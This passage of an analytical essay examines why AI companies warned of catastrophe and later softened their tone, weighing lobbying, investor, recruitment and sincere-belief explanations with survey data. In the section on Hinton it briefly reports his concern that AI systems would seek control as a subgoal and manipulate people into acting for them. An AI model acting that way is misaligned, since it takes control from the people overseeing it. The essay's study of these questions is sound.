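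Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation stayed high. If the distraction argument were right, that concern should have fallen. Participants in general were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence that the public can hold more than one fear about AI at a time. It is weaker evidence about parliaments, because reading a few headlines in a survey is different from years of coverage, and because a legislative committee with time for one bill has to choose between two concerns, while a voter can hold both. The agenda-setting that worried Wei's experts happens in committees and ministries, where nobody has run an experiment.

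Research money may also be more limited than people's capacity to worry. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collect complaints from researchers who study AI's present harms about those who study extinction risk. One is that extinction research draws funding, students and officials' attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. Those who study extinction risk dispute that they have more resources. A count of grants and staff could settle much of this, but it would not show that companies had intended the result.

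The record of companies' requests suggests that they didn't need a distraction. In 2022, OpenAI wrote to EU officials asking for lighter rules on present uses of its models and didn't mention human extinction.

### Voluntary rules in place of law

The third plan would be to frighten governments into acting quickly and then offer them a voluntary agreement. The events of summer 2023 seem to fit this plan. Companies warned of extinction from AI in May, made voluntary commitments at the White House in July, and set up their own industry body five days later. Kayser-Bril notes that von der Leyen praised the American commitments seconds after quoting the extinction statement. Goanta and colleagues observed in 2023 that, right after the statement came out, the United States and the EU agreed to draft a voluntary code of conduct "within weeks".

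That last coincidence is weaker evidence than it seems. American and European officials announced the code at a meeting in Sweden that began the day the statement was released, and governments plan such meetings well in advance. The White House commitments are better evidence, although the Biden administration also wanted them because Congress was unlikely to pass a law soon.

Companies' requests over the whole period fit the voluntary version better than the licensing version. OpenAI opposed strict rules in 2022 and SB 1047 in 2024, and asked for a voluntary federal partnership in 2025. Google preferred self-regulation in 2016 and changed little afterwards. This is also the outcome Wei's experts feared most.

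But warnings of catastrophe played almost no part in these requests. In 2025, for example, OpenAI argued for relief from state laws mainly by citing competition with China. When companies lobbied for weak rules, they usually praised innovation or played down danger, as other industries do. OpenAI issued its most frightening statements in the same months that it asked for binding rules, which doesn't fit the explanation that it used fear to keep the rules voluntary.

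Frightening a government is also a risky way to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues make this point about distraction, and it applies even more here. Lawmakers in California and New York took the companies' warnings seriously enough to write bills with penalties, and the companies then had to spend money and sacrifice goodwill to weaken them.

### How safety documents build authority

Talking about risk might benefit a company less directly, by making it seem like the natural authority on the subject. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, looked for this in 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept the top 25 relevant results for each company. They used critical discourse analysis, a close-reading method for examining how a text makes some arrangements of power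 seem normal. Two researchers developed a set of codes by labelling sample documents independently, and one of them then coded the whole collection.

They found that the companies claimed authority in three main ways. One was technical expertise, as when OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Another was moral purpose, as in OpenAI's statement that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The companies also pointed to formal bodies and well-known names. OpenAI listed a retired general among the advisers to its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic announced that the head of a Washington think tank had joined the trust that oversees its mission.

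De and colleagues also separate responsibility from accountability. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility, which they divided among themselves, their users, governments and civil society. They were much vaguer about accountability, meaning who would answer for a particular harm. They accepted the need for regulation but wanted it to be "surgical", in Anthropic's word, and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

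Comparisons with other industries had some of the same effect. Anthropic compared its tests to monitoring nuclear power stations and test-flying new aircraft. De and colleagues think such comparisons make AI seem both momentous and manageable. But outside inspectors can shut down nuclear plants and ground airliners, while AI companies mostly inspected themselves.

The documents show that safety language can raise a company's standing. The method can't settle whether the companies wrote them for that purpose, because almost anything a company writes can count as building authority. For example, Google wrote that leaving some decisions about AI to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues read this as strengthening Google's authority over the remaining decisions, since it treated these ones as exceptions. They may be right, but if Google had claimed those decisions for itself, that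 would have counted as a claim to authority too. De and colleagues also did not compare AI companies with drug makers or banks, which publish similar pages about responsibility and committees but don't suggest that their products could end civilisation.

### What a warning tells investors and researchers

The publicity explanation depends on different audiences drawing different conclusions from the same warning. An investor who hears that a company's technology could overpower humanity may conclude that it can also do a lot of profitable work. A researcher who already worries about AI hears that the company shares the worry and would be a more decent place to work than one that laughs at it. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that sceptics see the companies' warnings as part of an effort to make their products seem all-powerful. Some critics use the word "criti-hype" for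 criticism that accepts and spreads a seller's inflated claims.

Economists have a reason to doubt that words alone would attract money and talent for long. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that an employer can learn something from a signal, such as a university degree, only if it is harder for unsuitable people to get. Any company can publish a paragraph about extinction. If that worked, every competitor would soon do the same, and readers would learn nothing from it. A delayed product or a lost contract is more informative because a company that didn't care about the risk would be less willing to accept either.

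#### Money

The evidence that warning about risk helped companies raise money is weak. Anthropic completed two large funding rounds before it published its warnings, though its early investors may have heard more in private. OpenAI raised far larger sums in 2024, when its tone was milder than in 2023. Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies under a chief executive who dismissed the danger.

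A leaked pitch deck, which TechCrunch reported on in April 2023, gives some idea of what Anthropic told investors. Anthropic was seeking billions of dollars for a much more capable model. It said that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best ones in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Anthropic was telling investors directly how powerful the models might be, so it did not need to frighten them and hope they would infer the commercial value. The claim about getting too far ahead to catch is also in tension with the worry about races that Anthropic had published the month before.

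Safety did become part of the pitch later. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Anthropic stressed responsible development to investors in 2026 while seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. That emphasis might reassure a bank or hospital choosing a supplier. It is closer to advertising a safety feature than to citing the risk of extinction as proof of the technology's power.

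#### Staff

The evidence on recruitment is better, and some of it comes from the companies. Amodei has said that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and Sutskever's 2016 email shows that OpenAI's founders valued their public principle of openness partly for its effect on hiring.

Several prominent hires fit the recruitment explanation. Jan Leike left OpenAI over safety and within weeks had joined Anthropic to work on much the same problems (The Verge, *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*). In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he had left Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, and would help design the character of Anthropic's models. At Open Philanthropy he had led a team that studied hypotheses it summed up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy,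 going to Anthropic*). A company that mocked such ideas would have struggled to hire him.

These people are well known and explained themselves in public, so they may not be typical. Most engineers who join a leading laboratory could be there for the pay, the computers or their colleagues. To measure the effect of warnings on recruitment, a researcher would need to know how many people turned down higher offers elsewhere, and the companies don't publish that.

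#### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on the initial training of models, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its safety efforts, according to the *Journal* report. He resigned on 8 September and left the industry. He thought the safety work was earnest but had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

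Coxon expected people to call this publicity, and wrote in his announcement that it was "not a marketing stunt". More than 100 million people saw his posts, a few weeks before Anthropic was due to publish its prospectus. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. Giving up those shares was a real sacrifice, given the valuation Anthropic was seeking. But he still held shares in OpenAI. If warnings make AI companies look more valuable, his would have helped OpenAI too, although he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

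The idea that Anthropic arranged the resignation is even less likely. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that banks preparing a share sale try to prevent this kind of publicity. They would hardly have welcomed Evan Hubinger's admission, made the same week, that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A marketing department might want customers to hear that a product is powerful, but it wouldn't want them to hear that the company doesn't know how to control the next one.

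Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they think a competitor would go faster if they stopped. Their reasoning is close to Anthropic's own argument for building powerful models, which Coxon accepted when he took the job and rejected four months later.

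His case shows that a reputation for caution can attract staff but also create problems for the company. People who join because of a warning may take it more literally than the company would like, and may resign publicly if they think the company has stopped acting on it. A company that used such warnings only to recruit would therefore be hiring people likely to expose it. Another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned in February with a letter saying that "the world is in peril". Semafor published a mock prospectus warning investors that employees might leave if the company stopped letting them frighten everyone on social media.

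### Telling a benefit from a motive

The hires and the friendly meetings with ministers show that AI companies benefited from warning about catastrophe, but the warnings may still be true. To show that the companies gave them for that reason, a critic would need to know what the companies would have said without those benefits.

Some kinds of record would help.

| Evidence | Would suggest that the benefit was the reason | Would suggest that it was a by-product |
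|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists' internal plans for licensing in 2023 | They set the threshold by asking which rivals it would catch | They set it by asking which models might be dangerous, even if their own would be caught first |
| Drafts of public warnings | Communications staff add or strengthen the warning to attract press or applicants | Researchers write the warning and communications staff try to soften it |
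| Presentations to investors | Danger appears as proof of how large the market could be | Danger appears as a cost, a delay or a reason not to invest |
| Conduct when a warning stops paying | The company drops the warning, with no new evidence about the danger | The company repeats it to readers who may punish it for doing so |

Only the last row can be checked from public documents. OpenAI stopped asking for licences when the politics changed, and Altman did not say what he had learned about the danger in the meantime. This supports the left-hand column, while Anthropic's repeating its warning to prospective shareholders supports the right. Neither case is conclusive, because OpenAI continued to call the risks potentially catastrophic and Anthropic had legal reasons to disclose them.

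The other three kinds of record mostly remain private. Freedom-of-information requests produced OpenAI's paper to the EU, but they cover only what a company sends to officials, not what its staff write to one another beforehand. Lawsuits can uncover internal messages too, but those from Musk's case date mainly from OpenAI's early years, before it had a popular product or a bill to lobby against. California's suit over OpenAI's safety practices could eventually produce drafts and internal messages from the years when the warnings were most useful to the company.

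## Changed beliefs and outside pressure as explanations

AI companies may have begun to warn of catastrophe in 2023 because the technology had started to frighten the people who build it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within four months of each other and did things that many researchers had thought were decades away. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control a superhuman machine can reasonably leave the problem to others if they expect no such machine for fifty years. If they come to expect one within ten years, silence is much harder to justify, even if they think the machine no more dangerous than before. This would also explain why rival companies issued similar warnings in the same few months, and why people with nothing to sell joined them.

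Sincere updating can mean three things, however. Some leaders may have come to believe in the danger for the first time. Others may have believed in it for years and felt freer to say so once the public was paying attention. Those who sounded milder after 2023 may have come to think the danger was smaller. These possibilities are hard to distinguish using the leaders' own statements, because the leaders had businesses to protect. People without that interest make a useful comparison.

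### Two public changes of mind

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. On 1 May 2023 he announced his resignation. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought smarter-than-human AI was "way off". GPT-4 in particular changed his mind, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*.

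Hinton concluded, for reasons beyond GPT-4's test scores, that digital intelligence might be better than biological intelligence, which he had not believed before. GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a human brain but seemed to know much more than any person. Many copies of one model can also learn different things and share them immediately. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, quotes him comparing this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

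Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* how Hinton came to worry about people losing control of AI. Hinton expected people to let AI systems set their own subgoals, and thought a system would soon find that more control helps with almost any goal. He thought it wouldn't need a body, because a machine much more intelligent than people could manipulate them into acting for it.

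Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, describes a slower change in his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling superhuman AI and understood its argument, but he carried on with his work because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away.

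When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. He had expected reasoning to require new ideas, yet GPT-4 was then visibly better at it, probably without any new design principle. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. After reading more about safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

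Both men were admitting that they might have spent their careers on something harmful, which people don't do lightly. The admission brought them publicity, but neither was selling a model or seeking a licence. Their accounts are good evidence that a well-informed person could sincerely become much more worried in early 2023.

Changed beliefs are a weaker explanation for the statements of the companies' founders, because Altman, Dario Amodei and DeepMind's Shane Legg had all discussed the dangers of AI years earlier. A change of belief could still explain why someone like Kevin Scott of Microsoft, who has less of a public record on the subject, signed the extinction statement.

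Hinton's resignation is also evidence that a job can keep people quiet. He said he wanted to discuss safety without worrying about Google's business, and added, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." Even so, in March 2023, while still employed there, he said it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reports that he told Google that same month that he was leaving, so he may already have felt freer to speak. If a famous scientist of 75 with a part-time job held back for Google's sake, executives with more to lose probably did too.

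### What AI researchers thought

LeCun did not change his mind, and three prizewinners are too few to represent a field. Surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, cover many more researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the respondents, 82% worked in academia and 21% in industry, so some worked in both.

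Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The group repeated the question in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which drew its respondents from six conferences and journals. The later journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the three survey years.

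| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June | June to August | October |
| Responses (response rate) | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share wanting more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

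The median, or middle answer, did not change. The mean is higher because a minority of very worried respondents pulls it up. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, while 25% gave it no chance. The share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell to 38% in 2023.

Worried researchers might have been more likely to answer the survey, and AI Impacts has ties to people who work on AI safety. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, so that figure did not come from enthusiasts alone. The medians for industry and academic researchers were both at least 5%.

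The 5% figure is harder to interpret. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts also asked one random group about the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and another about the chance that it does so because people can't control it. The medians were 5% and 10%, respectively. The second outcome is a case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The surveys show that the typical respondent did not dismiss extinction, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

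The typical respondent did not share the companies' alarm either. In 2023, about 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

In October 2025, Grace wrote that she had run a fourth survey in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found in spring 2026 that a different panel of experts had raised its average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 over nine months, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8. But 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, so a higher forecast of impact doesn't necessarily mean greater fear.

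### Which moved first

In 2016, Google and the White House both treated general AI as distant, as did the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed that summer. But the researchers' median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, and Google's submission to the White House mentioned no comparable risk.

Companies began to speak about the danger of AI well after many researchers had privately accepted it. Support for more safety research grew mainly between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In the summer of 2022, nearly half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. At that time, Anthropic had published no warning about catastrophe, and OpenAI was about to tell EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system.

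Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform people moved 13 years earlier, but their estimates of the danger did not rise. This is consistent with leaders having long believed the danger was real and coming to expect it sooner. It is less consistent with the whole field having concluded from the evidence of 2023 that AI was more dangerous than it had thought.

The timing of GPT-4 also suggests that public attention influenced when OpenAI spoke about risk. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, so its leaders had known what it could do for about six months when Altman wrote that OpenAI would treat the risks as existential. They had commercial reasons not to discuss an unreleased product, but if GPT-4 changed their minds, they waited to say so until ChatGPT had made AI a public subject.

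Altman's post and Anthropic's "Core Views" both appeared before Hinton resigned, so the companies were not copying him. The extinction statement came out four weeks after his resignation, with his name and Bengio's at the top. Executives could therefore sign it without looking eccentric, which probably made it easier for some of them to say in public what they had said in private for years.

### Investors, lawyers and regulators

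Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, focused more on why the founders later sounded milder. In December 2024 he argued that they had worried about AI for years, and that their statements from a decade earlier were probably close to what they believed. As their companies grew, they had to answer to investors, lawyers and regulators, and in DeepMind's case to executives at Google. He suspected that fear of regulation mattered most. He also wrote that companies no longer needed talk of doom to attract money and engineers, if they ever had.

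Lovely's examples include a November 2023 interview in which Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," less than six months after signing the extinction statement. Lovely allows that the founders' views may really have changed as they watched AI develop, but he warns that ChatGPT's usual obedience is no reason to think anyone could control a superintelligence.

If investors were the main cause of the changes, companies' statements about risk should soften around the time of large investments. Product launches might have the same effect, since few companies want to frighten customers.

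| Period | Money or product | Public language |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2023 | Microsoft invests billions more in OpenAI; OpenAI releases GPT-4 | OpenAI warns of existential risk, then of extinction |
| March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude | Anthropic publishes "Core Views" six days earlier |
| September 2023 | Amazon announces up to $4 billion for Anthropic | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards aren't ready |
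| September to October 2024 | OpenAI announces $6.6 billion of investment | Altman publishes "The Intelligence Age", which doesn't mention extinction |
| September 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion | Anthropic endorses SB 53 |
| June to October 2026 | Anthropic prepares to sell shares | Anthropic names existential risk in its prospectus |

Only the 2024 row clearly supports the prediction. OpenAI published its starkest warning six months after Microsoft's investment. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates Anthropic's $13 billion round to 2 September 2025, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a state safety law, six days later. SB 53 was a light law, but the endorsement suggests that Anthropic's new investors could tolerate it.

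Regulation is a somewhat better explanation for OpenAI's change of tone. When Altman published "The Intelligence Age", SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. But Altman had already sounded milder in November 2023, three months before Scott Wiener introduced the bill.

The events of 2026 are a harder test because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which is when pressure from investors and lawyers should be greatest. Anthropic was also in conflict with the US government. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, identified the problem as the government's power to shut the company down. Lovely's argument seems to imply that Anthropic would become more cautious in what it said.

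Instead, its warnings became sharper. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, when Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, warned of extinction that September, he stressed that the risk from current models was low. He said he was worried about AI systems that help to build ever more capable successors. Speaking for himself and not for the company, Samuel Marks, another senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said AI developers think that what they are building might wipe out humanity. He named commercial pressure as one reason they pushed ahead anyway. If he is right, that pressure influenced what companies built more than what they said.

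Part of the explanation is that a lawyer may prefer a chief executive to say little about disaster in an interview, but want the same disaster described fully in a prospectus. The State of AI pointed out that if Anthropic played down the risk in its prospectus, a serving head of alignment science would be on record contradicting it. The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. If the allegations in California's lawsuit are true, OpenAI was also franker with investors, telling them about far more incidents with its agents than it told the public.

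Lovely was therefore probably right that outside pressure affects what founders say, but it can lead them to say either more or less about risk. The effect depends on whether the people applying the pressure are more likely to punish a company for alarming them or for leaving something out.

### How belief and interest mix

Hinton gave several compatible reasons for leaving Google: he was 75, he had changed his mind, and he wanted to speak freely. A company's warning can also have several causes. A founder's fear may explain why the company talks about extinction at all, a product launch may explain the timing, and legal advice may explain why the word doesn't appear in the annual report.

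Self-interest may also change the belief itself, which is harder to detect. Bengio wrote that he had been "looking the other way" before 2023 because people find it painful to think their work could be destructive and take comfort in reassuring arguments. He had only his reputation and sense of purpose to protect. An executive who has just raised billions of dollars has a much stronger motive to find such arguments convincing. That executive could be sincere, and their private emails would then match their public statements, so even a complete archive of messages might not reveal the money's influence.

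### Who founds an AGI company

Belief in the danger also affected who worked at these companies. In 2010 or 2015, most AI researchers did not think AGI was worth attempting. The few who did expected it to be enormously powerful, and people who expect that are more likely to worry about it. DeepMind's and OpenAI's founders came largely from this small group, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. All three companies then hired others who shared their views.

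This makes it easier to believe that the founders' warnings were sincere. It also makes their agreement less impressive, because they did not reach the same view independently. An unnamed employee told Obsolete that the founders' concern was usually genuine. That may have been right, but genuine concern among people who joined partly because they were concerned gives outsiders little evidence about the size of the risk.

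Amodei's estimate of the danger, 10% to 25%, is well above the surveys' usual median. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, which may help explain the gap. The founders may know arguments that most researchers have never studied. Or they may have spent so long among people who accept those arguments that they no longer notice the weak points. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. That fits both readings, since studying the risk can make people more worried, but people who are already worried can also be more inclined to study it.

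A company's language can also change because its staff changes, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose a laboratory has ten senior people, five who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and five who put it at 2%. Their average estimate is 11%. If three of the more worried people resign, the average falls to about 7%. OpenAI lost a group of worried people when Amodei and his colleagues left at the end of 2020, and more when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May 2024.

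### The softening of 2024, explanation by explanation

The softening is clearest in the optimistic essays that Altman and Amodei published in the autumn of 2024.

Altman promised abundance in an essay he published nine days before OpenAI announced its $6.6 billion of investment. If OpenAI had relied on fear to show investors how powerful its technology was, that was the time to use it, so the essay counts strongly against the idea that fear was part of the sales pitch for that round. It doesn't rule out a publicity motive, because promises of abundance also attract money and staff.

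The version of regulatory capture in which companies seek licensing also fails to explain 2024. A company that wanted costly rules should have stressed the danger while Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, but OpenAI opposed the bill. The version in which companies want weak rules fits OpenAI's behaviour, but it fits Anthropic's less well, because Amodei had given the bill qualified support.

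Both men would have sounded more alarmed if they had come to believe in the danger or had become freer to talk about it. Either change may explain their alarm in 2023, but not why they sounded less alarmed a year later.

Altman may instead have come to believe that the danger was smaller. Nothing in the record rules this out, and fewer researchers saw a high chance of an extremely bad outcome in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey. But he did not point to any discovery about how to control superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio, who could use the same public models, were still worried enough in 2024 to support SB 1047. OpenAI may have had reassuring results that outsiders hadn't seen, though it would have had good reason to publish them. Grace's 2024 survey could show whether researchers without OpenAI's interests had also become less worried that year.

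The departures of May 2024 might explain a milder tone on OpenAI's website, but they can't explain a change in what Altman wrote under his own name.

Outside pressure could explain both essays, although it would have worked differently on each man. Altman's new investors wanted a more conventional company, and a bill his company opposed was awaiting a signature. Amodei wanted to correct his reputation for pessimism, and Amazon announced another $4 billion for Anthropic six weeks after his essay. He said he wrote it because people need hope as well as fear, and he continued to warn about risk, both of which suggest that he had changed his emphasis rather than his beliefs. The evidence doesn't show whether Altman was less afraid or just had more reason to sound that way, and having a reason to sound less afraid may have helped to make him so.
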